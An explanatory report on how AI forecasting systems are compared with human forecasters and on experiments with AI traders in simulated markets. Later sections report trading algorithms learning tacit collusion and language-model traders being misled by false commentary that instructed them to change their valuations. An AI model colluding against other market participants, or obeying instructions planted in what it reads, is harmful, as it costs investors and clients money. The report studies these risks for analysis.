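Two public contests, the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench and Metaculus's FutureEval tournaments, collect forecasts from hundreds of AI systems before anyone knows the answers. By late 2026, both ranked the best AI systems roughly level with the best human forecasters. They reached that result in very different ways, and ForecastBench's result is disputed.

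### How ForecastBench compares AI with people

A round of ForecastBench has 500 yes-or-no questions. Half are market questions, which the institute takes from forecasting platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus. One of these questions asked whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. The other half are dataset questions, which software writes from templates and public data series such as share prices and economic statistics. The two halves count equally towards the overall score.

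*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an analysis of the benchmark's data and code, describes the rules in more detail. For each market question, entrants see the market's price from ten days before forecasts are due. To be ranked, a system must answer at least 95% of the questions, and any it leaves unanswered are scored as forecasts of 50%, so it can't get a good score by answering only the easy ones.

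New systems wait 50 days before they join ForecastBench's main leaderboard, because early rankings are unstable. Even after 50 days, only about 70% of the systems in the top quarter on market questions stay there. A preliminary board ranks systems sooner, typically after ten days, but only on dataset questions. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reports that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary board in March 2026, but three of them had fallen below by mid-April.

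The human scores come from 39 superforecasters who answered once, in July 2024. Later systems answer new questions, so the institute estimates how hard each question was and adjusts the scores. On market questions, it subtracts the squared error of the market price from the forecaster's, so a forecaster who always matched the price would score zero.

In July 2026 the institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it could no longer statistically distinguish the accuracy of several systems from that of the superforecasters. Its test calculates the probability, called the p-value, that luck alone would produce a gap as large as the observed one if both sides were equally accurate. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi AI's system, 0.15 and 0.16 for xAI's entries, and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's. Cassi's system was also the first to rank above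 the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

A high p-value doesn't prove that two forecasters are equal, and only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions have resolved. By the previous section's sample-size calculation, 57 questions would be enough to reliably detect only a Brier gap of about 0.05 or more, even if both sides had answered the same ones. The institute describes its results as more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead.

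### FutureEval's head-to-head scores

FutureEval avoids the extrapolation by having people and AI systems (bots) answer the same questions in the same season. Metaculus ran its spring 2026 tournament from January to April with 173 bots and 297 scored questions. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of those questions. They had three days for each one and could read and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots had the last 90 minutes and couldn't see the professionals' forecasts or discussion.

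Metaculus compares the Pros' combined forecast with that of a team of ten bots. It picks the bots by their results on questions the Pros did not answer, so a bot can't get into the team through luck on the questions used for the comparison. To calculate the head-to-head score for a yes-or-no question, Metaculus divides the probability the bots gave the actual outcome by the probability the Pros gave it, takes the natural logarithm, and multiplies by 100. For example, the score is −20 if the Pros gave the actual outcome 60% and the bots gave it about 49%.

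| Season | Bots against Pros | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 |

The summer result comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), and its interval in the table was calculated from the p-value. The Pros still led in both 2026 seasons, but neither lead was statistically significant. The p-values, 0.247 for spring and 0.935 for summer, aren't directly comparable because the spring test was one-sided. A two-sided test would give about 0.49 for spring. The series has no score for the second half of 2025, so it can't show when the gap closed.

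Individual Pros did better than the team scores suggest. In spring, nine of the ten ranked above every bot, and in summer four did. Most bots are well behind the Pros. When Wilson combined all 274 summer bots into one team, the team scored −12.08, about as far behind the Pros as the best ten bots had been in 2024. The claim that AI has caught up with the best human forecasters therefore describes only a few selected systems.

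The rankings also don't help much in choosing among those few. The average scores of the top ten spring bots ran from 13.2 to 18.9, with intervals about 8.5 points wide, and Metaculus could not clearly separate any of them. Preseen's two bots came second and fifth, Mantic's fourth and Cassi's sixth, and seven of the ten makers were hobbyists.

The choice of comparison group can make a ranking look much better than it is. Metaculus reports that one of its bots ranked 33rd against 1,130 humans in the Spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, placing it in the top 3%. Most of those people answered only some of the questions. The bot also ranked 33rd against the 54 people who answered more than three-quarters of the questions, which is below the middle of that group.

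### A human baseline from 2024

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts, published the main objection to the parity claim eight days after the announcement. *Not So Fast* points out that AI systems keep improving while the human scores stay fixed at July 2024. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although research on superforecasting finds that teams do better. Good Judgment says about eight people answered each question on average, while even a basic commission from the company would use sixteen or more.

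Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but the objection is sound, though limited. ForecastBench tested superforecasters in one hurried exercise, and they can probably do better. AI systems also get repeated attempts. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, superforecasters complain about this and about the many data-heavy questions. Developers also now know the templates for the dataset questions and can tune their systems to them, whereas the superforecasters had not seen them beforehand.

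The best reply comes from FutureEval, where the human forecasts are fresh and the Pros can confer. *Not So Fast* cited Metaculus as support because the Pros had until then beaten the bots "by a large margin". About six weeks later, Metaculus published the spring results, and the margin had nearly disappeared. The gap is now too small to measure in two contests with different questions, people and scoring. ForecastBench's result is therefore hard to attribute to a stale baseline alone, at least for questions that resolve within a few months.

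The institute planned a new superforecaster round for fall 2026. New forecasts would remove the two-year gap, but Good Judgment warns that repeating the same design would only make the forecasts more recent. If the superforecasters again work alone and under time pressure, a loss would be weak evidence about the quality of what a client gets from a full team.

ForecastBench's published scores can also change when nobody has changed a forecast. In April, Good Judgment correctly reported that superforecasters led the best AI on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8 on the Brier Index, where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100. By August the superforecasters' score had fallen to 75.6, behind Cassi's 76.6. Dominus traced the fall to the index, which adds back the average difficulty of all the market questions asked so far, and the pool had become harder. The superforecasters'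 margin over the market had stayed at 0.0173 on the Brier score throughout, so anyone who compared only the April and August figures would have wrongly concluded that they had got worse.

### Whether anyone beats the market price

Good Judgment's other objection is that some systems may simply be copying the market, which would be of no use to a customer who can already see the price. The institute itself had found that when it showed GPT-4.5 the market prices, the model's forecasts correlated 0.994 with them and matched the price exactly on 26 of 122 questions.

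Dominus used 423,396 forecasts on resolved market questions to test how many entrants had done better than the market. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse. None did significantly better after a correction for running many tests at once. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close, with uncorrected p-values of 0.004 and 0.017.

The score behind the headline uses the market's price on the day forecasts were due, not the price that entrants were shown, as the headline implies. The due-date price was ten days more recent and somewhat more accurate, so some of the 442 may have matched or even beaten the price they were shown. On a cruder test, using the leaderboard's published scores, 75% of entries did no better than a forecaster who had copied the older price.

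Dominus also argues that Cassi and the superforecasters should be judged without the correction, because other people had singled them out weeks earlier. This argument holds for the superforecasters, who were in the benchmark by design, but it is weaker for Cassi. The institute had named Cassi's system because it ranked first, partly on the same questions that Dominus then used to test it.

The institute's own baseline models scored 51.5 on the Brier Index without the market price, barely better than always forecasting 50%. With the price they scored 68.1, but repeating it unchanged would have scored 70.9, so adding their own reasoning made the market's forecast worse.

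This is consistent with the parity result, because an AI system and a panel of superforecasters can be equally accurate while neither adds much to a market price that is free to look up. For questions with a busy market, a buyer should care far more about how much the system adds to that price than about whether it matches the superforecasters.

Some evidence suggests that good agents can forecast about as well as a prediction market without access to it. Wang and colleagues tested agents on 54 questions that Polymarket also covered, after removing prediction-market pages from the agents' searches. With search tools, six of eight models scored between 1.8 points below the market and 2.7 points above it on the Brier Index. Without search tools, all eight scored below the market. The sample is small and the test was a backtest, but the result suggests that agents can use public sources to learn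 roughly what traders know. Most questions that people bring to a forecasting agent have no market, so this ability may matter more to them than narrowly beating Polymarket.

A Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions was less encouraging. Good Judgment reports that the AI system matched the market but did not beat it. According to the system's rationale for one meeting, it had relied heavily on trackers of market expectations. Good Judgment says its own forecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. But the Federal Reserve makes only eight scheduled decisions a year, so the test is unlikely to have covered more than about a dozen.

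### FutureSearch's portfolios

Vendors can offer portfolio results, which are more exciting evidence than a leaderboard position. FutureSearch (2026) publishes the results of four portfolios that follow its forecasts, including three prediction-market portfolios that each started with $100,000.

| Portfolio | Period | Money | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi | February 26 to August 11, 2026 | simulated | +49.8% |
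| Kalshi | June 9 to August 11, 2026 | real | +5.9% |
| Polymarket | April 24 to August 11, 2026 | simulated | −19.6% |
| S&P 500 shares | August 5, 2025 to August 10, 2026 | simulated | +27.5% |

FutureSearch deserves credit for showing the Polymarket loss next to the Kalshi gain. It also lists 214 individual positions, including the losing ones, and gives the forecast and market price for most of them. Few sellers of financial predictions disclose as much, and the detail lets an outsider see where the profits came from.

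One bet supplied $26,609 of the roughly $30,200 that FutureSearch's two simulated prediction-market portfolios gained together, or 88%. FutureSearch gave a candidate for mayor of Seoul an 87% chance of winning, slightly below the market's 90%, so its simulated portfolio bet against him at ten cents on the dollar, and he lost. Simply excluding this bet would be unfair, because a strategy of buying long shots will always depend on a few big wins, but most of the profit came from an event that FutureSearch itself had considered unlikely.

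Four of the listed bets, chosen for contrast, show how far profit and accuracy can diverge.

| Question | Forecast | Market | Outcome | Brier score | Market's Brier score | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul candidate wins | 87% | 90% | no | 0.76 | 0.81 | +$26,609 |
| Hormuz shipping normal by end of May | 18% | 37% | no | 0.03 | 0.14 | +$2,346 |
| US–Iran peace deal by June 30 | 25% | 53% | yes | 0.56 | 0.22 | −$4,000 |
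| Russia–Ukraine ceasefire agreement by June 30 | 88% | 8% | no | 0.77 | 0.01 | −$3,645 |

Together these four bets made about $21,300, although their forecasts were on average much less accurate than the market's. In the last one, the agent may have misread the terms of the contract rather than the course of the war, since another market on a Russia–Ukraine ceasefire had already paid out as "yes" in May. Users can ask about this miss only because FutureSearch published it.

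The 214 positions also amount to far fewer than 214 independent tests. Four bets against a US–Iran peace deal, with deadlines from mid-June to the end of December, lost about $14,100 in total when the deal was reached. Several bets that shipping through the Strait of Hormuz would stay disrupted likewise won together.

The list leaves out the forecasts on which FutureSearch did not bet. The company forecasts many markets and bets where it disagrees most with the price. Its mistakes are most likely to turn up in those cases, since a large disagreement with a good market often means that the forecaster has missed something. Nobody can tell from this selection whether the company's forecasts as a whole are well or poorly calibrated. A reader would also need to know how many trading strategies FutureSearch tried before it settled on these.

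It is also unclear whether anyone would have taken the other side of the simulated trades. One entry records 147,690 shares at a cent each, and a real buyer might have pushed the price up well before buying that many. Real trades avoid this problem, and FutureSearch's real account has a public trading history on Kalshi. In August, however, none of its 70 open positions had settled. The account was up $5,910, of which $3,745 was the estimated gain on open positions. The other $2,165 may have come from positions it sold early. Publishing the settled results, with fees and all deposits and withdrawals, would make this the easiest of the four claims to check.

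### The stock portfolio

The share portfolio has a longer history, and its reported results have weakened over time. FutureSearch's *Can AI Forecast Stocks Through Fundamental Analysis?* reports that by May 2026 the portfolio had a Sharpe ratio (return divided by volatility) of 3.1 and an alpha (return not explained by exposure to the market) of 21% a year. By August these had fallen to 1.45 and 10.9%. The S&P 500 had a Sharpe ratio of 1.51 over the same year, so an index fund would have returned slightly more for each unit of risk.

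These figures also omit commissions, dividends and the cost of borrowing the 231 shares that the portfolio sold short (a bet that a price will fall). Alexander reports in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* being told of a "market-neutral portfolio" that was beating the stock market by 25%. If this was the same portfolio, that description no longer fits, because in August it was ahead of the index by four percentage points, and its returns moved about half as much as the market did even though it holds equal dollar amounts in long and short positions.

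One year of prices is a weak test of this product. FutureSearch forecast each company's revenue, margins and payouts through 2035 and calculated what the company should be worth. It valued Ford at $167 billion, nearly four times its market value, yet the portfolio bet against Ford because other carmakers looked even cheaper. A profit would therefore support the ranking within each industry but would not test the valuations. The revenue forecasts would be easier to check. Companies have reported several quarters of results since August 2025, so FutureSearch could compare each forecast with the reported figure and with what Wall Street analysts expected at the time.

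### Preseen's Kalshi winnings

Preseen's founder told Alexander about turning $35 into $2 million on Kalshi. That would be a gain of about 57,000 times, which Alexander later rounds up to 100,000. Alexander believes the story, and it may well be true, but he reports only the two sums and the period, not the deposits, losing bets, fees or number of accounts. If the company added money along the way, or if ten other accounts started with $35 and went to zero, the two sums would be much weaker evidence of forecasting skill. An outside accountant could settle this in an afternoon with complete Kalshi statements for every account the company controls.

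Customers could learn little about future performance from even a fully audited gain. The founder said he couldn't repeat it, because his AI had already taken the easy money and rivals with similar systems were now competing for the rest. The gain also came partly from speed, since a system that scans hundreds of markets a week can profit from stale prices that a careful human would also have spotted, given the time.

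Preseen has better evidence than this story. It came third in the Spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, and de Neufville, who works with the company, links to forecasts on its public pages, including one on whether the NASDAQ will fall 65% from its peak by the end of 2030. South Park Commons says Preseen has "the best public record in the field", but it invested in the company and is not a neutral judge. Tournament results are much more persuasive because Metaculus does the scoring, but they should be read together rather than one at a time. Preseen's bot Chestnut came fifth in the spring bot tournament but was about 40th partway through the summer Metaculus Cup.

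### When a backtest contains the answer

Live contests are slow, so vendors also rely on backtests, in which an agent forecasts past events as if they had not yet happened. Their weakness is leakage, which occurs when the agent gets information from after the forecast's supposed date. The outcome may be in the model's training data. The agent may also find it through search, even on a page that looks old. A news article from March can carry a sidebar of August headlines, and a page's owner can rewrite the text without changing the address. The order of search results can also reveal later information, because an obscure page often rises to the top only after events have made it important.

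To keep the models from using later information, Wang and colleagues posed every question as of July 1, 2026, after the training cutoffs of all the models they tested, and had a separate model review each live web page for such information. The reviewer saw neither the question nor the answer, so it couldn't favour pages that pointed to the right answer. It withheld 16% of about 300,000 pages. When it rechecked 3,087 decisions with more reasoning effort, it found that it had let through 14 pages containing later information.

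They also ran the models without search. The best one scored only 55 on the Brier Index, close to the 50 that a forecaster gets by always saying 50%. A model that remembered the outcomes would have scored higher. Searching an archive of pages saved before July 1, which couldn't leak the outcomes, gave about four-fifths of the improvement that the full search tools did, so most of the benefit from searching didn't come from leaks.

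Vendors can check their own backtests for leaked outcomes. FutureSearch (2026) ranks first on its own backtest of 2,386 questions, just ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, whose training data runs to May 2026 and overlaps with the dates of the questions. FutureSearch asked Opus 5 about five hard-to-guess events from that May, such as the winner of the Kentucky Derby, and it got none right. Opus 5's advantage over other models was no larger on questions that resolved close to its training cutoff, and it made fewer near-certain forecasts than most of them. FutureSearch concludes that no outcomes leaked, but acknowledges that a model with more recent general knowledge may search better.

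The checks are persuasive, but they also show that buyers can take little on trust. Where developers had not published a cutoff, FutureSearch measured it by testing the models on dated events. When asked directly for their cutoffs, two of the three models gave dates that were months off.

A vendor that runs its own backtest chooses the questions, even if the backtest is clean. FutureSearch came first on its own test, second of 284 in the summer FutureEval bot tournament, and 19th of 506 on ForecastBench's main leaderboard in autumn 2026. All three are good results, but the last two are better evidence because someone else set the questions.

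### Which version made the record

AI makers have often replaced a system by the time it has a record. FutureEval lets outside bot makers change their models and instructions during the season, so a bot's final score may combine the results of several different systems. Cassi improved its research and forecasting steps between January and July 2026. Because of the 50-day wait on ForecastBench, a customer who looks up a vendor's result will nearly always see the score of an older system than the one the vendor now sells.

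Upgrading to a newer model usually helps, but not always. On FutureSearch's test of web research, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.502 at its high setting, lower than the older Opus 4.6, which scored 0.553. A model's settings can matter as much as which model is used. In the spring tournament, Metaculus ran GPT-5.1 with the same prompt at two levels of reasoning effort, and it averaged 11.3 points at the high level and 4.6 at the standard one. A vendor could halve its costs by lowering the reasoning effort and still truthfully say that it uses the same model.

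Some vendors would argue that their whole history should count because customers are buying the company's skill at building forecasters. That's reasonable for a firm that has improved steadily for years, as weather services have, but the firm should still disclose the changes. It can mark each forecast with the version that made it, including the model, settings and search tools, and keep the old version running on new questions for a few months after an upgrade. Both versions then answer the same questions, which shows the effect of the change directly.

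### What a usable track record contains

Somebody other than the vendor has to time-stamp every forecast in a record before the outcome is known. A tournament does this automatically. For private forecasts, a vendor could deposit a sealed copy with an auditor or publish a hash, as Foresight Arena's entrants would. The sealed or hashed text has to include the exact wording of the question and the rule for settling it, or a dispute like the one over the ceasefire can't be resolved later.

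A vendor's record also has to include every question, or at least every question selected by a rule the vendor fixed in advance. In MiniBench, a two-week Metaculus tournament, FutureSearch came first of 203 bots in the round that began on September 7 and 17th of 407 in the round that began on October 19. The company lists both results, along with nine others, but a less scrupulous vendor would advertise only the September result. The record should also include withdrawn forecasts and retired bots. Where customers' questions are confidential, an auditor can publish the scores without the questions.

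Each score needs a baseline, which should be the best forecast the customer could have had for free. For a question with a market, that is the market price at the time of the forecast, and the record should show whether the agent saw it. For a data series, it might be the latest value or the historical average. Without a baseline, a vendor can earn a good Brier score by answering questions whose outcome is hardly in doubt. About half of ForecastBench's market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100%.

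Results for each subject are important because an average can hide a subject on which the forecasts are useless. Wang and colleagues found that their agents averaged 63.2 on health questions but 49.1 on culture, a worse score than they would have earned by always saying 50%. Search made several models less accurate on geopolitics, perhaps because so much of what they found was other people's speculation. A city government and a film distributor could buy the same system because of its overall score and get forecasts of very different quality.

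The record should also separate forecasts by horizon, the time between forecast and outcome. FutureEval's spring questions all resolved by the end of May. ForecastBench includes questions about dates up to ten years away, but those resolved so far are mostly the ones with the shortest horizons. Neither contest yet shows how well any agent forecasts outcomes many years away, such as the rate of colds in 2040.

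## Experiments with AI traders in simulated markets

A track record shows how often one system is wrong, but not whether its competitors are wrong on the same days. Economists have begun to test this in artificial markets, where the experimenter decides what an asset is really worth and what each trader knows. The results look contradictory at first: in one experiment, language models copied the crowd less than human professionals did, but in another, more capable models traded more alike.

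### Repeating a human herding experiment

In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, the Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee (2025) gave language models a trading game that 32 finance professionals in London had played for a 2009 study by Cipriani and Guarino. An asset is worth either 0 or 100, with equal odds. Eight traders take turns in random order, and each can buy one unit, sell one unit or do nothing. Each trader gets a private signal, white for good news or blue for bad, that is right 70% of the time. Everyone sees the earlier trades but not the signals behind them.

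A computerised market maker sets the price at the asset's expected value, given the trades so far. The price starts at 50, and in the first version of the game a single purchase raises it to 70. The next trader should then value the asset at about 84 with a white signal and 50 with a blue one, so they should buy on white and sell on blue. Herding is never profitable in this version because the price already reflects the information from earlier trades.

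In the second version, the market maker puts the chance of any news at only 15%, so it treats most trades as random and moves the price slowly. Two purchases in a row raise the price only to 58. Traders with a signal know there is news. After those two purchases, even a trader with a blue signal should value the asset at about 69 and buy, so following the crowd is the profitable choice.

Hansen and Lee ran the game with four models: Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Meta's Llama 3 and Amazon's Nova Pro. Like the professionals, each AI trader said in every round what it would do with a white signal and with a blue one, so the answers show whether the signal affected its decision.

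| Decision | Professionals, version 1 | Models, version 1 | Professionals, version 2 | Models, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow own signal | 45.7% | 61.0% | 50.9% | 97.4% |
| Follow one signal, no trade on the other | 19.6% | 29.5% | 20.1% | 2.6% |
| Same trade on either signal | 19.0% | 9.4% | 12.0% | 0% |
| No trade on either signal | 12.3% | 0.1% | 16.5% | 0% |
| Trade against own signal | 3.4% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |

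The first row shows the share of decisions that Hansen and Lee call rational, and most of the gap between 97% and 51% is not due to herding. In a revised version of the paper, Hansen and Lee (2026) estimate that the professionals followed the crowd in only about 5% of decisions in the first version of the experiment and 6% in the second. The professionals refused to trade much more often than they herded. The models never herded, so they herded only slightly less than the professionals.

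### Why the models ignored the crowd

In the second version, herding would have been the better choice in 37% of the models' decisions. In one game, four of the first six traders had bought, one had sold and one had done nothing, and the price stood at 62. Claude 3.7 calculated that with a blue signal the asset was worth 30, so it would have sold. The correct value was 83. Claude had used only the 70% accuracy of its own signal and left out the earlier trades.

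About 99% of the two Claude models' explanations in this version contained the same calculation, compared with 4% of Llama's. A model's stated reasons may not have produced its choices, but here they fit the choices well. In the first version, the same mistake led two agents to value the asset at 30 even on bad news, so they bought regardless of their signal after the price had fallen to 16. The models avoided herding largely because they overlooked the information in other people's trades.

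The models almost never herded, even when Hansen and Lee told some of them to act as professional traders who maximise profits for their firm or, in another test, made each unit of the game's currency worth a million pounds. Herding became common once Hansen and Lee told the models, round by round, that following the crowd was now optimal.

With that hint, the models herded in 47% of their decisions in the second version. Claude 3.5 and Llama herded 75% of the time, Claude 3.7 40% and Nova Pro never. The average expected profit per trade rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the game's currency, but this overstates the hint's benefit, because the models' own herding created more chances to herd profitably. No real trading firm could give such a hint, since it would have to know the right answer already. Hansen and Lee use the hint to represent a firm's training of a model on trading profits, which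 might teach the model to herd without anyone intending it.

Hansen and Lee also simulated 100 rounds of trading with these patterns of behavior. When traders behaved like the models without the hint, the price settled quickly at the true value. When they herded like the models with the hint, the typical price error shrank even faster, so a risk manager who looked only at the typical run would prefer the herding traders. But in a few of their runs, the price ended almost 100 points off because the first signals had been wrong.

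Hansen and Lee also changed the colors so that red meant good news and green meant bad news. Claude 3.5 got every decision backwards, selling on good news and buying on bad, although the instructions explained the colors. The Claude 3.5 traders weren't copying each other, so their mistakes don't count as herding, but this result is more worrying than the herding results because everyone who relied on that model would have lost money at the same time. Claude 3.7 was hardly affected, so newer models may not make this mistake. Llama began to follow the crowd in some rounds, which raised herding from zero to about 9% of all the models' decisions in the second version.

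### Measuring how alike different models trade

Ross and colleagues, whose work on shared errors came up earlier, tested whether different models also behave alike. They gave seven models 64 market scenarios that varied in the gap between a share's price and its fair value, the recent price trend, volatility and analysts' views. They ran each model five times on every scenario and averaged its orders.

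Any competent trader buys an underpriced share, so agreement alone shows little. Ross and colleagues therefore estimated how strongly each model's orders respond to the gap between price and value:

order = constant + slope × gap + remainder.

If a model usually buys 15 shares when a share is $20 too cheap but buys only 9 in one such scenario, the remainder is −6. The correlation between the two models' remainders across the scenarios was then calculated for each of the 21 possible pairs of the seven models.

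The correlation was higher for more capable pairs. Two factors together explained 58% of the variation in correlation across pairs: the pair's average score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, and whether both models came from the same company. Only the test score was statistically significant. Ross and colleagues found that averaging any number of these models would remove only about half of the variance of a single model's remainder. By the formula for averaging similar forecasters, the whole group is worth about two independent models.

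The finding about shared providers seems to be only weak evidence against the usual advice to buy from several companies. The study lists eight models, two each from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, so a test with seven of them would include only three pairs from the same company. With so few, even a large effect could easily go unnoticed. The 21 pairs also reuse the same seven models, so they are not independent, which probably makes the link with capability look more certain than it is.

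Noise could also explain that link, because weaker models tend to give more erratic answers and random noise lowers any correlation. Averaging five answers reduces the noise but doesn't remove it. Measuring how consistent each model's answers are from one set of five to another would show how much of the trend comes from noise.

A shared remainder means that the models respond alike to something other than the gap, but not necessarily that they are making the same mistake. For example, two models that both buy less when prices are volatile may both be acting sensibly. Finding out whether the shared response does any harm requires a market simulation.

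### The same models with true and false information

Ross and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of trading in one stock. Its fair value started at $100, jumped to $120 after a third of the rounds and fell to $90 after two-thirds. In each run, AI traders that all used the same language model competed with noise traders, who buy and sell at random. The AI traders saw recent prices, their own cash and shares, and a slightly inaccurate estimate of the fair value.

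The price stayed closer to fair value as AI traders replaced noise traders. With only AI traders, the average gap between price and fair value was about $1.30 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, $1.70 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and $2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet, the most capable of the three, did worst because it placed the smallest orders for a given gap. Acting alike helped here because all the AI traders were pushing the price toward fair value.

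In another set of runs, the traders also read eight pieces of market commentary every round. In the false version, all eight said that the estimate of fair value was 25 to 30% too high and told traders to use a lower one. When the fair value rose to $120, a trader who believed this would have valued the share at around $90 and, with the price still near $100, would have sold when buying was right.

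The damage grew with the share of AI traders. When all the traders were AI, the average gap between price and fair value was five to seven times as large as in a market of noise traders alone. Every order the models placed moved the price towards fair value when the commentary was harmless, but when it was false, 68% of the Gemini model's orders did so, 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's. A customer looking at a track record from ordinary months would have seen only the perfect scores and had no warning.

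The models could easily do worse than noise traders, though, because noise traders read nothing and so can't be misled. Human fund managers might have sold too after seeing eight analysts agree, but the experiment included no people. The commentary also gave instructions, so the experiment tested both whether the models would follow a bad instruction and whether they could recognise a bad claim.

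The simulation shows that a crowd of similar traders can keep prices accurate while their information is good, then drive prices far off when someone corrupts a source they all use. Someone manipulating such a market would need to deceive only one model. The simulation doesn't establish the claim in the paper's title that better models can create riskier systems. It compared three models one at a time and never combined them in one market.

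### A run on an investment fund

A sell-off can start even without false information if investors leave a healthy fund because they expect others to leave. In the European Central Bank research bulletin *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) compared how two kinds of AI behave in that situation.

The paper *Ex Machina* describes a fund with 50 investors, 30 of whom can leave early. An investor who leaves early gets 1 immediately. The payoff from staying depends on how strong the fund's investments are, on a scale from 0 to 1, and on how many others leave, because the fund has to sell assets at a loss to pay them. At a strength of 0.6, staying pays 1.2 if nobody leaves, 1 if 20 others leave and 0.79 if 29 do.

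At that strength, as at any strength between about 0.5 and 0.77, it makes sense to stay if most others stay and to leave if most others leave. Below that range everyone should leave, and above it everyone should stay, whatever the others do.

One group of simulated investors used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. Each investor kept a running estimate of the payoffs from leaving and staying, and usually chose the option with the higher estimate. It sometimes chose at random instead, but less often as training went on. Anand and colleagues trained these investors for 500,000 rounds. The other group was 30 copies of DeepSeek's language model R1, which received the rules as text and reasoned about what to do.

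The Q-learning investors and the copies of R1 all left when the investments were very weak and stayed when they were very strong. In the middle range, the Q-learning investors still acted together, all leaving below about 0.56 and all staying above it. The copies of R1 split, even though they had the same instructions. At 0.55, some stayed because they assumed the others would too, since that was best for everyone. Others prepared for the worst and left.

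Anand and colleagues set the model to answer with as little randomness as possible. They attributed the split to tiny numerical differences between runs that were enough to move the model from one defensible line of reasoning to another. Running a model again with the same instructions may not reproduce the decision that lost a client money, so a vendor who might have to account for a decision needs to keep the original log.

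Anand and colleagues then replaced the certain return with a gamble with the same average return. At a strength of 0.8, the fund paid double with a probability of 80% and nothing otherwise. The language model behaved almost exactly as before, because it compared average payoffs. The Q-learning investors now withdrew from the fund even at strengths where staying was the better choice regardless of what the others did.

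This happens because of their learning rule, which sets the new estimate after each round of staying to 0.9 times the old estimate plus 0.1 times the latest payoff. At a strength of 0.8, staying is worth 1.6 on average if nobody leaves. Five defaults in a row cut an estimate of 1.6 to 0.94, less than the certain 1 from leaving. The investor then starts to leave and rarely gets a chance to learn that staying was better. Five defaults in a row are unlikely at any given moment but almost certain at some point in a long training period. Each investor who leaves also makes staying worse for the rest.

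Psychologists call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either. The effect also shows how a careful vendor could end up with a dangerous product, since every investor learned from real outcomes and nobody gave them false figures.

The language model's copies were more consistent when each received its own private, slightly inaccurate reading of the fund's strength. All 30 adopted the same kind of rule, leaving if the reading fell below a threshold. At a strength of 0.55, 16 copies left and 14 stayed because their readings differed. The results were similar when Anand and colleagues rewrote the instructions without equations. However, the experiment used only one language model and three rounds of answers, so other models might split differently.

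### Trading algorithms that learn to collude

In one experiment, the Q-learning investors in a fund all ended up worse off. In other markets, algorithms of this kind have learned to coordinate for their own benefit at everyone else's expense. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates reinforcement-learning traders with private information about an asset's value.

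Suppose two traders know that a share priced at $100 is worth $110. If both buy heavily, the price jumps and most of the profit disappears. If both buy slowly, each makes more, but each is tempted to buy faster than the other. Competition normally prevents this restraint. Dou and colleagues found that their algorithms could sustain it "without agreement, communication, or intent", and that the algorithms earned more than they would have under competition.

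They identify two ways this happens. When random trading adds little noise to prices, the algorithms learn price-trigger strategies. Each holds back as long as the price behaves as expected but trades aggressively if a price move suggests that a rival has stopped holding back, and the threat of this retaliation keeps them all cautious.

In other conditions, restraint comes from a flaw in how the algorithms learn, which Dou and colleagues call over-pruning. An algorithm tries an aggressive strategy, loses money through bad luck and drops the strategy too early. This resembles the hot stove effect, except that here the mistake is profitable because rival algorithms make it too. When informed traders hold back, prices reflect less of what they know, so other investors bear the cost of trading at less accurate prices.

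It is hard to hold anyone responsible for collusion like this because the firms exchange no messages that an investigator could find, and each firm could truthfully say that it had told its algorithm only to make money. The evidence is in the pattern of trades across several firms.

### Why traders who don't herd can still fail together

Hansen and Lee's results are compatible with those of Ross and colleagues. Hansen and Lee tested for herding, while Ross and colleagues tested for correlated responses, which don't require traders to copy each other. Nearly all traders can therefore be wrong at once even in a market without herding.

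Such a failure is unlikely in the herding game because a computer draws each trader's signal separately. If eight traders have independent signals that are each right 70% of the time, the chance that all eight are wrong is about 1 in 15,000. If all eight instead ask the same model to read the same company report, and the model is right 70% of the time, they are all wrong 30% of the time. They would all still count as rational in Hansen and Lee's table, because each follows their own signal.

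Hansen and Lee mainly argue that traders who rely on their private information will react in more varied ways, which makes markets more stable. They add that if investors also use AI to interpret the news, the signals themselves may become more alike. Many investors probably use AI this way. The reassuring result therefore applies mainly to traders who bring separate information to the model, and much less to people who ask a chatbot what a headline means for their shares.

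The split among the copies of R1 is also consistent with this, since they disagreed where the rules of the game allowed two reasonable answers and agreed where there was only one. Similar models are therefore most likely to act alike when they are all given a strong reason to, even a false one, such as the false commentary in Ross and colleagues' market. A survey of how much the models' advice varies in quiet times could easily miss this.

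Better forecasts make it rarer for users of a shared model to fail together, but they don't remove the danger. If the model is right 95% of the time instead of 70%, its users fail together 5% of the time instead of 30%. But they may also trust a more accurate model with more money, so each failure could do more damage.

### What simulated markets leave out

None of the language-model experiments includes borrowed money. In real crises, a fund that has borrowed to invest may have to sell when prices fall, and its sales push prices down further. The simulations therefore probably understate the harm from shared mistakes.

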